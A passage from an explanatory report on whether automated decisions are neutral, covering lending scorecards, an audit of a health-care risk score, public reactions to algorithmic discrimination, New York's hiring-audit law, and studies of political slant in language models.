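The second dispute concerned Earnest, a student-loan company. In July 2025 it agreed to pay $2.5 million to settle allegations that included harm from artificial intelligence, according to *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, 2025). Earnest denied the allegations.

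The discrimination claim centred on a scorecard, not a learned system. According to the settlement, the Massachusetts Attorney General's *Assurance of Discontinuance*, people had chosen the scorecard's factors and weights because they thought these would predict default. Until September 2017, one factor was the average default rate among borrowers from the applicant's college. The attorney general alleged that this penalised Black and Hispanic applicants more often than white ones, but did not allege that the scorecard used race.

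A college's default rate may well help predict whether a graduate will repay, but it describes how other people behaved. The settlement does not report whether the rate improved on predictions made from the applicant's own finances, and the attorney general alleged that Earnest had never tested its models for disparate impact. Under the credit law in force before regulators changed Regulation B in 2026, Earnest could not have answered that complaint by leaving race out of its models.

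Earnest's staff also reached different decisions for some applicants in similar circumstances. Until 2018, underwriters could override the score without a written policy on exceptions. The attorney general alleged that the company then designed a later model, at least in part, to replicate those decisions. If so, Earnest repeated the mistake of St George's medical school, whose computer program had copied its assessors' prejudices. The settlement required annual testing and barred Earnest from using a college's default rate or rank.

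### The meanings of "neutral" that survive

Evidence from lending supports the claim that software can apply one rule more evenly than people do, most clearly where bank staff had wide discretion. Leaving race and sex out of a model also protects applicants from disparate treatment. But neither that nor the model's lack of intent does much about unequal credit records, which explain most of the gap in mortgage refusals.

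The evidence is weaker that learning weights from data makes a system fair to everyone it scores. The data describe some people better than others, so a model can use the data correctly and still refuse more applicants who would have repaid from one group than from another. These studies tested models built for lending, not the general-purpose language models that researchers have since tried as underwriters.

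A lending model also reflects values other than accurate prediction. When a lender refuses someone for having too little credit history, that person loses a chance to build more. A lender could approve some of these applicants to learn how they repay, much as the exploring résumé model gave interviews to unfamiliar candidates. It would bear the losses from defaults, while rival lenders could also use the improved credit files. A lender that maximises profit on each loan therefore has little reason to do this, but a government that wants wider access to credit might pay lenders to approve such applicants.

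## Whether automated decisions are questioned less, 2018 to 2026

The Apple Card dispute began with one customer's complaint on Twitter and ended with a regulator analysing Goldman Sachs's lending data. Supporters of learned systems see this kind of check as an advantage, because an investigator with access to a model can rerun it in ways that are impossible with a loan officer. Critics reply that people are less likely to ask for a check when a computer made the decision, because they assume it was neutral. Both claims can be true, since automated decisions could be easier to investigate but questioned less often.

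### The auditability argument

*Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2019), by Jon Kleinberg, Jens Ludwig, Sendhil Mullainathan and the law professor Cass Sunstein, makes the fullest case that software is easier to check than people are. Its main claim is that discrimination is easier to prove if software made the decision, "or at least it should be".

The argument starts from the difficulty of proving that a person discriminated. An employer accused of rejecting women may lie about the reasons or not know them, since people often construct explanations for their choices afterwards.

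Screening software involves two algorithms that an investigator can examine. A "trainer" uses past data and a chosen outcome to produce a "screener", which scores each applicant. If a company's screener rates women lower, an investigator with the trainer's records can look for the cause in the outcome the trainer was set to predict, in the inputs, or in how well it used them. The gap may also come from unequal schooling or some other disadvantage outside the process. The investigator can also change one detail of an application and run the screener again, as staff did at St George's in 1986. None of this requires reading the code, which often would not reveal what the program will do.

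Kleinberg and colleagues also argue that proper checks on the trainer could justify giving a model information about race. Suppose teachers' recommendation letters rate pupils from one racial group 10 points too low. A screener without data on race will rank a pupil from this group with a 70-point letter below someone from another group with 75 points, although the first pupil will probably do better at college. A trainer that has data on both race and past students' college grades can learn to add the 10 points back. This corrects a consistent bias if the grades are fair, but it would not help with the noise in thin credit files. Using race this way could also count as disparate treatment.

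The argument depends on companies storing the training data and every other component, and making them available for testing. Otherwise, Kleinberg and colleagues warn, discrimination could become even harder to detect than it is now. Eric Loomis, for example, could not test the COMPAS formula because it was a trade secret. Kleinberg and colleagues also call it "naïve – even dangerous" to treat "algorithmic" as meaning "objective". They want people to trust a system because somebody has checked it, not because its weights came from data, so their case for algorithms does not rest on the neutrality argument.

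In a 2018 *Harvard Business Review* article, *Want Less-Biased Decisions? Use Algorithms*, Alex Miller pointed out that human decisions are very biased and complained that critics of algorithms rarely ask how well the same institutions would do without them.

Critics answered that the comparison leaves out how institutions use software. Institutions often buy it to save money and then provide no way to appeal its decisions. One program can also repeat the same mistake everywhere it is used. Cathy O'Neil's book *Weapons of Math Destruction* describes a student with bipolar disorder who applied for summer jobs at several grocery stores and was rejected by all of them because they used the same personality test.

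In Arkansas, a computer program cut the home care of Tammy Dobbs, a woman with cerebral palsy, by 20 hours a week, and she could not get an explanation. A court case eventually revealed errors in the software that affected people with cerebral palsy or diabetes. Miller's side can say that the errors could be found, though critics can reply that finding them took a lawsuit. In Colorado, a benefits system contained more than 900 incorrect rules, some of which denied health coverage to pregnant women. People had written those rules by hand, so this objection applies to automation in general, not only to learned systems.

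### An audit of a health-care score

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019) is the best example of what an audit can achieve. It was written by Ziad Obermeyer, Brian Powers, Christine Vogeli and Sendhil Mullainathan. They studied a commercial score that American health systems use to choose patients for extra care, such as help from dedicated nurses. By industry estimates, tools of this kind score about 200 million people a year.

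The data covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital. The model did not use race. Patients in the top 3% of scores qualified for the programme automatically, and the software prompted doctors to consider enrolling other patients above the 55th percentile.

The algorithm predicted each patient's medical costs for the following year. It was fair by that standard, because patients with the same score had roughly the same costs whatever their race. But at the cut-off for automatic enrolment, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. Obermeyer and colleagues traced the difference to spending. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, care for Black patients cost $1,801 less a year, for reasons that may include difficulty in getting to appointments, distrust of doctors and worse treatment by them. A model that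 predicts cost accurately will therefore underestimate how ill Black patients are.

They then trained three new models in the same way, changing only the target. The table describes the top 3% of patients chosen by each model.

| Target | Share who are Black | Share of all patients' costs | Share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Cost of emergencies and hospital stays | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
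| Number of active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Every model predicted all three outcomes reasonably well, yet the share of Black patients almost doubled between the first model and the last. The study's best-known result is a larger increase, from 17.7% to 46.5%, in the Black share of patients automatically enrolled. It comes from a simulation that swapped healthier white patients for sicker Black ones until the two groups were equally ill at the cut-off. The simulation used patients' actual health, which no model has in advance, so the table is a better guide to what a new target could achieve.

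Doctors did little to correct the score. Of the patients in the programme, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% if patients had been picked at random from those with the same scores, and the difference could easily be chance. The share would have been 26.9% if doctors had picked the patients with the worst predicted health at each score.

After finishing their analysis, Obermeyer and colleagues contacted the manufacturer, which found the same problem in its own data on 3.7 million patients. At equal scores, its Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than its white patients. Retraining the algorithm to predict a combination of health and cost cut that excess to 7,758, a reduction of 84%, again without using race. Retraining several thousand doctors would take longer, and its effect could not be measured as exactly.

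This success depended on access to the hospital's records, which contained the model's inputs, scores and target, as well as laboratory results that showed how ill people were. Companies usually keep such information private, so outside researchers have to guess why a gap exists.

Access alone was not enough to expose the problem. The Society of Actuaries had already compared ten widely used models, including this one, by how accurately they predicted cost. That test could not show that using cost as the target was itself the problem. There was some reason to use cost, since the programme was partly meant to save money. An audit can show how many Black patients would be selected under each target, but the health system has to decide what the programme is for.

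### "Mathematically incapable of bias"

A year later Pedro Domingos, a retired computer science professor, wrote an opinion article against what he saw as the politicisation of AI. It described algorithms as "mathematically incapable of bias". Domingos argued that formulas with no information about race or sex can no more be racist or sexist than *y = ax + b* can, and that "debiasing" them means adding bias.

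The statistician Andrew Gelman replied on his blog that if *x* is biased, then *ax + b* will be biased too. The health-care score, for example, was calculated correctly, but it was based on spending, and hospitals spent less on Black patients who were equally ill. Gelman did agree with the article that whether a number is biased depends on the setting, and that trying to remove a bias can make matters worse because people seldom know its exact size. Trying can also help, as it did when the manufacturer changed the score's target. Someone who thought the programme should select the costliest patients could still call that change an added bias, so the disagreement is about which target to choose.

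Part of the dispute is over what "algorithm" refers to. Kleinberg and colleagues distinguish the trainer from the screener it produces. The trainer may be a general mathematical procedure that makes no reference to race, even when the screener ranks Black patients too low. Stinson adds that locating a bias is separate from deciding who is responsible for it. A developer who gives a faultless procedure the wrong target is still responsible for that choice.

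### Less outrage at the same discrimination

Psychologists have tested whether the public reasons as Domingos does. The largest set of experiments is in Bigman, Wilson and colleagues' *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination* (2022). Participants read about a technology company that hired almost no women because its application screener rated women lower than men. Half read that the screener was an algorithm and half that it was a human resources specialist.

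The table shows average answers on scales from 0 to 100. The last column gives the difference, measured in standard deviations, where 0.2 is usually called small and 0.5 medium.

| Rating | Participants | Algorithm | Human | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The screener was objective | 230 | 51 | 25 | 1.04 |
| The screener was motivated by prejudice | 230 | 54 | 72 | 0.69 |
| The screener discriminated | 230 | 80 | 89 | 0.41 |
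| Outrage at the discrimination | 770 | 61 | 73 | 0.42 |
| The company is liable for intentional discrimination | 225, all men | 49 | 67 | 0.61 |

Most people still thought that the algorithm had discriminated. The biggest change was in how objective they thought it was, even though they had just read that it systematically marked women down. The difference in outrage became statistically significant only after Bigman and colleagues added participants to the 240 they had first recruited. Adding participants after a non-significant result can produce false positives, but five further experiments on sex, race and age discrimination also found less outrage at algorithms. The differences ranged from 0.26, in a British sample chosen to resemble the population, to 0.80.

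Among 155 employees of Norwegian technology companies, those who said they knew the most about AI showed the largest gap between their outrage at a person and their outrage at a program. In an experiment with 783 people, outrage at an algorithm depended on what they were told about the company that made it. Average outrage on a seven-point scale was 5.85 for a human and 5.52 for an algorithm of unknown origin. Outrage at the algorithm rose to 5.83 if the company was known for treating women badly, and fell to 4.96 if the company was run by women and known for equal pay.

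The result on legal liability is less worrying than it looks, because the question concerned intentional discrimination. Software has no intentions, so a juror who gave the company a lower rating could have been applying the law correctly. In a disparate impact claim, the company's intent would not matter. Bigman and colleagues do not call the lower outrage irrational, but they worry that people feel less anger when a program discriminates, since anger is one of the things that make people act against discrimination.

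These participants knew that discrimination had occurred, because the story said that an outside audit had found it. In real life, someone first has to suspect it. In *Can algorithms legitimize discrimination?* (2021), Bonezzi and Ostinelli studied whether people see an unequal outcome as biased. They found that people do so less often when an algorithm made the decisions, because they expect it to treat everyone alike. Members of stigmatised groups made the same assumption. The study also found that this assumption made people more inclined to accept stereotypes and less willing to act. People who believe that the program judged women fairly may conclude that women are worse at the job. Jago and Laurin reported in 2021 that people regard algorithms as more impartial than human decision-makers and less capable of bias.

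Explaining the technology may not help much. *Lay Perceptions of Algorithmic Discrimination in the Context of Systemic Injustice* (2025) reports an experiment with 716 participants, some of whom were told that hiring algorithms learn from past human decisions. This information had no effect on their views.

In a 2025 University of Washington study, *No Thoughts Just AI*, Kyra Wilson and colleagues asked 528 people to choose job candidates with and without simulated AI recommendations. Participants chose candidates of different races at equal rates when they had no recommendations or unbiased ones. When the recommendations favoured one race, participants favoured it too, in up to 90% of cases. This is strong evidence that a human reviewer may not catch a biased system, but weaker evidence that participants followed the advice because it was labelled "AI", since the study did not test the same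 advice from a colleague. Participants also had no stake in the result, unlike the Kentucky judges who often overrode their state's risk score.

### Evidence of distrust

*People See Algorithms As More Sexist Than Humans* (Surdel, Bigman and Ferguson, 2022) reported four studies with 1,252 participants, who thought an algorithm was more motivated by sexism than a person who did the same thing. Bigman had earlier reported the opposite with other colleagues. The conflicting results suggest that the effect depends on details of the scenario or on who takes part, and that it may change as the public hears more about biased software.

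In a 2015 paper on "algorithm aversion", Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues found that people who watched a forecasting algorithm make errors lost confidence in it faster than in a human forecaster, even when the algorithm was more accurate. Such people may reject a useful system, but they have seen it make errors. A rejected job applicant usually sees only one decision and has nothing to compare it with.

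Many people object to using software for certain tasks at all. Bigman and Gray (2018) link people's aversion to machines making moral decisions with the belief that machines cannot think and feel. *The Technology of Outrage* (2024) similarly attributes some of the anger about AI to the thought of machines making decisions about people's lives without understanding fairness. Dietvorst and Bartels (2021) stress that tolerance varies greatly from person to person.

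One of Bigman and colleagues' own experiments measured how angry 458 participants were at a company before and after they learned that it had discriminated. Beforehand, anger was 24 points out of 100 at a company that screened applicants with an algorithm and 11 at one that used a person. Afterward, the figures were 65 and 60, a difference that could be due to chance. The discrimination increased anger less at the company with the algorithm, but that company did not end up facing less anger, so an employer cannot count on software to protect its reputation.

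In *Blaming Humans and Machines* (2023), participants blamed an AI system's developer and user more when the system gave a discriminatory reason for its decision, but they did not blame the system itself more. The law would also hold the developer and user responsible. Less anger at the system is a problem only if people are not angry at its developer and user either.

Attitudes to automated decisions also depend on who would otherwise decide. *Biased Humans, (Un)Biased Algorithms?* (Pethig and Kroenung, 2022) found in three studies with 1,107 participants that women were more likely to choose evaluation by an algorithm when the other evaluator was a man. A woman who thinks a male manager is probably prejudiced may reasonably choose the algorithm, even if it could be biased too.

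Distrust of software can help people correct their own decisions. *People see more of their biases in algorithms* reports that participants noticed more bias in decisions attributed to an algorithm than in decisions attributed to themselves, and were more willing to correct those attributed to the algorithm. This supports the auditability argument, since people who would defend their own judgement may accept the same criticism of a model.

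### New York City's audit law

New York City tried to ensure that automated hiring tools are actually audited. Under Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, an employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool.

The audit compares groups by sex and by race or ethnicity, using the same ratio of selection rates as the four-fifths rule. But the law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool, though it might be sued under other laws. The audit also does not have to show that the scores predict job performance.

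Employers have a good deal of control over whether the law applies to them. The city's rules cover a tool only if its output is the sole factor in a decision, counts for more than any other factor, or is used to overrule human conclusions. A company whose recruiters look at a score alongside a résumé can decide that the score is only one factor and so needs no audit. The University of Washington experiment suggests that such a score could still determine most of the choices.

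In *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues reported that student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers and found 18 published audits and 13 notices to candidates. Some of the other employers may have used no automated hiring tool, and others may have decided that theirs was exempt, so a missing audit does not prove that an employer broke the law. Wright and colleagues used the term "null compliance" because an outsider cannot tell these cases apart. Employers also have a reason not to publish, since an audit with bad results could help a rejected applicant sue.

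The New York State Comptroller reviewed the city's enforcement in December 2025. The responsible agency had examined 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible cases at the same companies. The agency relied mainly on complaints and had received only two in about two years, partly because calls to the city's helpline about such tools often didn't reach it. Three-quarters of the auditors' test calls never did.

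### When each claim holds

Auditing works best when an outsider has the inputs, the scores and a record of outcomes separate from the target the system predicts, as Obermeyer and colleagues did. ProPublica had COMPAS scores and arrest records but not the formula, so people argued for years about what caused the disparities it found. New York's published audits give only selection rates, which can show a gap but not whether qualified people missed out on jobs because of it.

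Software's advantage over people is also narrower than Kleinberg and colleagues imply. *Measuring disparate impact in human and machine decisions* (Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues, 2026) proposes a statistical method that works for both. It tests whether decisions favour one group over similarly qualified members of another, whatever the decision-maker intended. With good records, investigators can therefore find unjustified gaps in human recruiters' decisions too. But they cannot put one applicant back in front of the same recruiter with a different name, or retrain the recruiter on a new target and compare the results.

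The evidence that people question automated decisions less is strongest when they know little about a decision except that an algorithm made it, and when they think discrimination depends on motive. It is weaker when they know who built the system, have seen it fail, or did not want a machine to do the job. Nearly all of the evidence comes from ratings of hypothetical cases, so it does not show that fewer people complain or sue when a real program rejects them.

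Laws that depend on complaints may work poorly for automated decisions, because applicants may not know that a program scored their applications, or may assume that it treated everybody alike. Kleinberg and colleagues proposed a duty to keep the records and let outsiders test them, which would not depend on applicants suspecting a problem.

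## Values learned by language models, 2020 to 2026

A credit score or a hiring test predicts one recorded outcome, so an investigator can ask whether its developers chose the right target. A large language model has broader uses. Its developer first trains it to predict the next word in a very large collection of text, then to answer questions and follow instructions. Since OpenAI released GPT-3, an early example, in 2020, such models have become a common source of answers about abortion, taxes and elections, but no record of past cases contains the correct answers to those questions.

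The neutrality argument took new forms for language models. One version holds that a model trained on the writing of millions of people reflects all of them, and so has no single author's values. Another holds that a model has no personal interests to protect, and so resembles someone behind John Rawls's "veil of ignorance", who must choose principles of justice without knowing their own place in society. A third holds that developers can build a model to seek the truth, which is not partisan.

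Several developers have promised neutrality. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) begins, "ChatGPT shouldn't have political bias in any direction." Its *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) repeated the company's commitment to keeping ChatGPT "objective by default", under a principle called "Seeking the Truth Together". Meta wrote of its Llama models, "Our goal is to remove bias from our AI models", as quoted in Hagendorff's *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (2025). Elon Musk's company xAI presented Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by its model Grok, as a more neutral alternative to Wikipedia and a step towards "understanding the Universe", according to Vlahos, Bied and De Bie's *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026).

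In these statements, the companies promise to train their models to be neutral, which requires someone to decide what neutrality is. None of them claims that a model is neutral simply because it learned from a lot of text, and Meta conceded that leading models had historically leaned left.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, acknowledges in *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) that there is "no agreed-upon definition of political bias" and lists traits that it trains into Claude. *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025) counts Yann LeCun, then at Meta, among those who thought political neutrality in AI technically impossible.

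### From web pages to system prompts

Learned values are the priorities and trade-offs that a system acquires from its data, labels and training signal, whether or not anyone chose them. Some come from the research field. *Automating Ambiguity* (Birhane, 2021) identified 67 values in influential machine-learning papers, the most common being performance. A language model acquires the rest roughly stage by stage as a company builds it.

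First, the company chooses the training text. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 lists public web pages, public and private datasets, and text generated by other models. The company's web crawler skips sites whose owners opt out, so those sites are missing, as are people who publish nothing online. The generated text may also pass on the values of the models that wrote it.

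The company then filters the text. Anthropic, for example, uses classifiers and removes duplicates. Even removing duplicates affects how much of the text expresses each opinion. Suppose 900 websites reprint one article in favour of a policy, and 100 people each write their own article against it. Before the duplicates are removed, 90% of the articles support the policy, and afterwards about 1% do. Neither figure is clearly the right measure of what "everyone" thinks.

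Next, human raters compare two answers to the same request and choose the one they think is better. The developer trains a separate program, the reward model, to predict their choices, then trains the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Engineers call this reinforcement learning from human feedback. Fisher and colleagues note that people prefer models that reinforce their own views, so raters may choose an answer because they agree with it.

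Developers also train models on written guidelines. Anthropic rewards Claude for answers that better match traits the company has written down, such as discussing political topics "as objectively and fairly as possible".

Finally, a company can add a system prompt, a set of instructions that the model receives before each conversation. The company can change these instructions without retraining the model, and Anthropic has found that they can make "a substantial difference". Other businesses that build products on Claude can configure it to reflect their own values instead.

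Language models seem to get their political lean mainly from the training that follows the first, text-prediction stage, according to studies Hagendorff cites. If those studies are right, the lean cannot just reflect what people have written.

### When 60% of raters agree

A small example shows how ratings can turn a narrow majority into a near-unanimous one. Suppose 60% of raters prefer answer A to answer B. The standard preference model, known as Bradley–Terry, gives each answer a reward, r, and assumes that

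share preferring A = 1 / (1 + e^−(rA − rB))

A needs a reward lead of ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, to match a 60% share. At this point the reward model still contains the disagreement, because a 90–10 split would have produced a lead of 2.20.

The disagreement disappears when the developer trains the language model to earn high rewards. A penalty, whose strength is β, usually discourages the model from moving far from where it started. After training,

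odds of producing A = starting odds × e^((rA − rB)/β)

The table assumes that the model began by producing A and B equally often.

| Strength of penalty, β | Odds of A | Share of answers that are A |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 to 1 | 60% |
| 0.5 | 2.25 to 1 | 69% |
| 0.1 | 58 to 1 | 98% |
| 0.05 | 3,325 to 1 | 99.97% |

The model reproduces the raters' split only when β is 1. With a weaker penalty, which means stronger optimisation, it produces A nearly every time, and the 40% who preferred B are no longer represented. A user who sees only A cannot tell whether the raters were almost unanimous or narrowly divided.

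The result also depends on which raters the developer hires. Suppose 80% of younger raters prefer A, but only 30% of older ones do. A gets 60% of the votes if 60% of the raters are young, but 45% if only 30% are. With β at 0.1, that change in the mix of raters cuts A's share of the model's answers from 98% to 12%.

In practice a model can give far more than two answers, and raters might like one that presents both sides. Developers also no longer rely on ratings alone.

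### Values in writing

OpenAI publishes a Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. Anthropic publishes a constitution, and the company's *System Card* says that the later stages of training aim to make Claude's behaviour match the constitution's values. With these documents, the developers have brought back hand-written values, which older decision rules contained and learning from data was supposed to replace.

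Writing a model's values down as principles makes them easier to inspect. People outside a company cannot see that 40% of its raters preferred a different answer, but anyone can read a principle and disagree with it. In one of the traits Anthropic has used in training, Claude's role is "to inform", and it should not push people to challenge their own perspectives. A reader who thinks a good adviser should sometimes challenge a prejudice can take that objection to Anthropic.

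A constitution is still a less complete guide to a model than a points table is to a credit score, because the points are the entire scoring rule, while a written principle only guides training. Under another of the traits, Claude should avoid strong partisan stances on complex issues where "reasonable people can disagree". The phrase does not identify those issues, so Claude's answers depend on what it has learned to treat as reasonable. Anthropic also warns that instructing Claude through the system prompt is not foolproof. The documents describe how developers want a model to behave, and checking whether it does requires testing it.

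### Tests of political slant

Early researchers gave language models questionnaires designed for people. Studies in 2023 compared models' answers with those of 60 American demographic groups, or placed the models on the Political Compass, a test with an economic axis and a social one. Many found a left-libertarian lean. These studies are now mainly of historical interest, because they tested old models and because a multiple-choice answer may differ from what the same model writes in response to an open question. They also had no agreed standard of neutrality, since neither a score in the centre of a political test nor an exact match with public opinion is obviously neutral.

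In 2025 Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall asked the public to judge the political slant of language models. They put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) reports that 10,007 Americans compared anonymised answers in pairs, making 180,126 evaluations. Both Democrats and Republicans thought that nearly all the models favoured Democratic views. They rated Google's Gemini models the most neutral and OpenAI's the most slanted. People, particularly Republicans, perceived less slant when the models were given a short instruction to be neutral.

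This measures perception, and people can mistake an unwelcome fact for bias. But Democrats saw the same lean, so conservative resentment can't easily explain the result.

OpenAI and Anthropic published their own tests that autumn, while the Trump administration was stepping up its campaign against "woke AI", as Fortune (2025) reported. OpenAI wrote about 500 questions, covering 100 topics from five political angles each. It had one of its own models, GPT-5 thinking, grade the answers from 0 to 1 for five faults:

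- dismissing the user's viewpoint
- amplifying the user's political language
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering only one side
- refusing to answer without good reason

The older models o3 and GPT-4o had worst-case bias scores of 0.138 and 0.107, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. Emotionally charged questions produced more bias than calm ones, and charged liberal questions had the strongest effect. Even the reference answers OpenAI wrote to illustrate objectivity scored above zero.

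OpenAI estimated that less than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses showed signs of political bias. That total includes responses about recipes, homework and computer code, and the company says the rate is low partly because politically slanted questions are rare. If one response in 1,000 concerned politics, 0.01% of all responses would be 10% of the political ones.

Anthropic tested six models for even-handedness using 1,350 pairs of requests from opposing sides, such as requests for persuasive essays for and against a policy. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded whether each model had helped both sides equally well. Gemini 2.5 Pro was even-handed in 97% of pairs, Grok 4 in 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 in 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 94%, GPT-5 in 89% and Llama 4 in 66%. The Claude models had their usual system prompt, while GPT-5 and Gemini had none, so the setup may have affected the ranking.

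When GPT-5 regraded a sample, it agreed with Claude on 92% of pairs, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed only 85% of the time. The two models were therefore consistent graders, though models with similar training could also share a blind spot. GPT-5 and Claude disagreed most about Llama 4. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer sounded neutral but didn't do what the user asked. Llama 4's low score therefore depends partly on whether an unhelpful answer counts as biased.

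Before Sweden's 2026 parliamentary election, researchers had six models produce about 148,000 texts on 107 political issues and compared them with what the parties said in the campaign. Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) reports that most of the models usually ended up near the middle of Swedish politics and favoured no single party. Grok differed markedly on migration, crime and gender. The university says most developers seem to want inoffensive answers, while Musk has said he wants Grok to be closer to his own views.

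The political center is still a position, as Fisher and colleagues point out, and it differs from country to country. A model that is centrist on health care in Sweden might seem left-wing in the United States.

### Approval from both sides

Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, proposed a definition of neutrality that doesn't require a political centre. They first exclude any answer if another would win more approval from one side of an issue without losing any from the other. Of the remaining answers, the neutral one is the one whose approval is closest to equal between the two sides. A refusal that displeased both sides equally would not count as neutral if some other answer pleased both more.

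To test this, they chose 20 American disputes about values, such as abortion and gun control, and took 200 questions from Reddit posts, some calm and some angry. Five models answered in their usual way. GPT 5.4 also wrote an answer from each side's perspective, and a balanced one with a short paragraph for each side and a closing sentence on the trade-offs. Then 7,434 Americans gave their position on four of the issues and rated one answer on each, without knowing which model wrote it. The table shows average approval on a scale from 0 to 1.

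| Answer | More conservative side | More liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| Claude, usual | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Gemini, usual | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| GPT, usual | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Grok, usual | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| Llama, usual | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| GPT, conservative | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| GPT, liberal | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| GPT, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 |

Every model except Grok leaned liberal on average, though on school vouchers and hate speech most of the usual answers pleased conservatives more. Grok's two averages were almost equal, partly because its answers favored different sides on different issues. Both sides also liked Grok's answers less than the balanced answers, which came closest to the definition of neutrality on 60% of the issues.

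These figures suggest that ratings need not exclude the minority's views in the 60–40 example, provided that someone includes a balanced answer among the options. If 60% of raters are liberal and a developer rewards average approval, the liberal answer would score 0.6 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 0.47, or 0.64, and the balanced answer 0.69. On these averages, a one-sided answer would win only if more than 78% of raters were on its side.

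Some people do not want balanced answers. One participant wrote of school vouchers, "There are not two sides of this coin." On abortion, conservatives' approval of the balanced answer was 26% lower than of the conservative one.

Equal approval also has a value built into it, because it favours whichever side is harder to please. If conservatives distrusted AI and marked every answer down by 0.1, a developer would have to move the answers to the right to make the scores equal. There is little sign of this in the American data, where the two sides rated the balanced answer almost equally, but it could happen elsewhere. Stray and colleagues also limited the study to questions of value, so it does not show how to handle an issue on which one side has its facts wrong.

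### The same question in another language

A model with a single political position should keep it when the user changes language. *Clash of Languages* (Amayuelas, Siatras et al., 2026) tested 11 models in 16 languages on 14 topics. For every combination, the model wrote ten passages in favour of a position, ten against and ten that were meant to be neutral. A statistical classifier trained to tell the first two sets apart then placed the neutral passages on a scale between them. This method compared each model's neutral passages with the passages it had written for and against the position in the same language.

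The language of the request accounted for 62% of the systematic variation in where neutral passages fell, the topic for 26%, and all factors involving the model for 12%. Every language leaned different ways on different topics, so a developer could not fix the problem with one correction per language.

However, the 62% is a share of only the systematic variation, which made up 12% of the total. The other 88% came from differences between requests within the same model, language and topic, mostly in how the researchers had worded them. The study also used one set of translated phrases for all 11 models, so it cannot fully separate the effect of a language from the effect of that translation.

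Amayuelas and colleagues found that the values a model expresses in each language match the cultural values of that language's speakers no better than chance. This result does not support the idea that models reflect everyone.

Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri (2026), in *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models*, gave the Political Compass questionnaire to five models in English, Spanish and French. Four or five of the ten possible pairs of models swapped order between English and Spanish or French, depending on the language and the axis, though some of the models had scored close together in English. The broad pattern held with new translations, but the size and sometimes the direction of a shift changed with the wording or the questionnaire.

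Another study found the opposite. It used 239 statements from voting-advice websites and found very few significant differences across five western European languages. The effect may therefore be small between related languages, or depend on the test. Where it exists, users are unlikely to notice it, because someone who asks in Spanish doesn't see the answers that the same company's systems give in English. Audits and public benchmarks may also miss it, because most are in English.

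### An encyclopedia written by Grok

Musk had called Wikipedia "Wokepedia" before his company xAI launched Grokipedia in October 2025. Vlahos and colleagues compared the two encyclopedias' articles on 1,394 politicians who had served in government. Four models (Claude, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI's own Grok) rated each article on a scale from "strongly biased against" its subject to "strongly biased in favor". The study classified politicians as left-wing or right-wing using experts' assessments of their parties rather than an AI system's judgment.

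The judges rated 39% of Grokipedia's articles as biased, compared with 29.7% of Wikipedia's. Grokipedia's articles were more positive about politicians on the economic right and more negative about social liberals, whom Wikipedia's articles favoured. All four judges, including Grok, rated Grokipedia as less neutral than Wikipedia, although the gap in Grok's ratings was tiny.

The judges used a definition of neutrality based on Wikipedia's own policy, which could have favored Wikipedia. When the researchers repeated a sample of the ratings without this definition, 86% stayed exactly the same. A bigger problem is that the judges had very different standards. DeepSeek rated 87% of articles as neutral and Claude only 25%, so the percentages mean little on their own. The comparison between encyclopedias is more reliable, since all the judges agreed on which was more neutral.

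AI judges can also share a bias. *Political Alignment in Large Language Models* (Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues, 2026) found that models often labelled neutral news articles as left-leaning. The models correctly identified 19.2% of far-left content but only 2.0% of far-right content. A judge with those errors would be more likely to miss a right-wing slant than to see one where there is none, although detecting favouritism towards a politician is a different task.

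Replacing Wikipedia's volunteer editors with a model mainly changed which politicians got favourable articles and did not make the encyclopedia more neutral on these measures.

### Whether training for harmlessness leans left

Hagendorff accepts that most models lean left and argues that they should. Developers commonly train models to be helpful, harmless and honest. They take "harmless" to mean avoiding hate speech, discrimination and exclusion, and moral psychology research finds that liberals put particular weight on harm and fairness. Conservatives also value loyalty, authority and sanctity, which developers' guidelines leave out. "Honest" means following the best evidence, and denial of climate change or of vaccines' effectiveness is more common on the far right. Hagendorff concludes that a model trained to be harmless and honest will "necessarily" lean left, and that removing the lean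 would make it more harmful or less truthful.

The part about honesty is persuasive for questions of fact. A model that gave equal space to the claim that vaccines do not work would be inaccurate, even if that made it more politically balanced. Hagendorff also cites research in which training models to be more truthful made them lean further left. But Stray and colleagues chose disputes about values and still found a liberal lean in four of five models, which respect for facts cannot easily explain.

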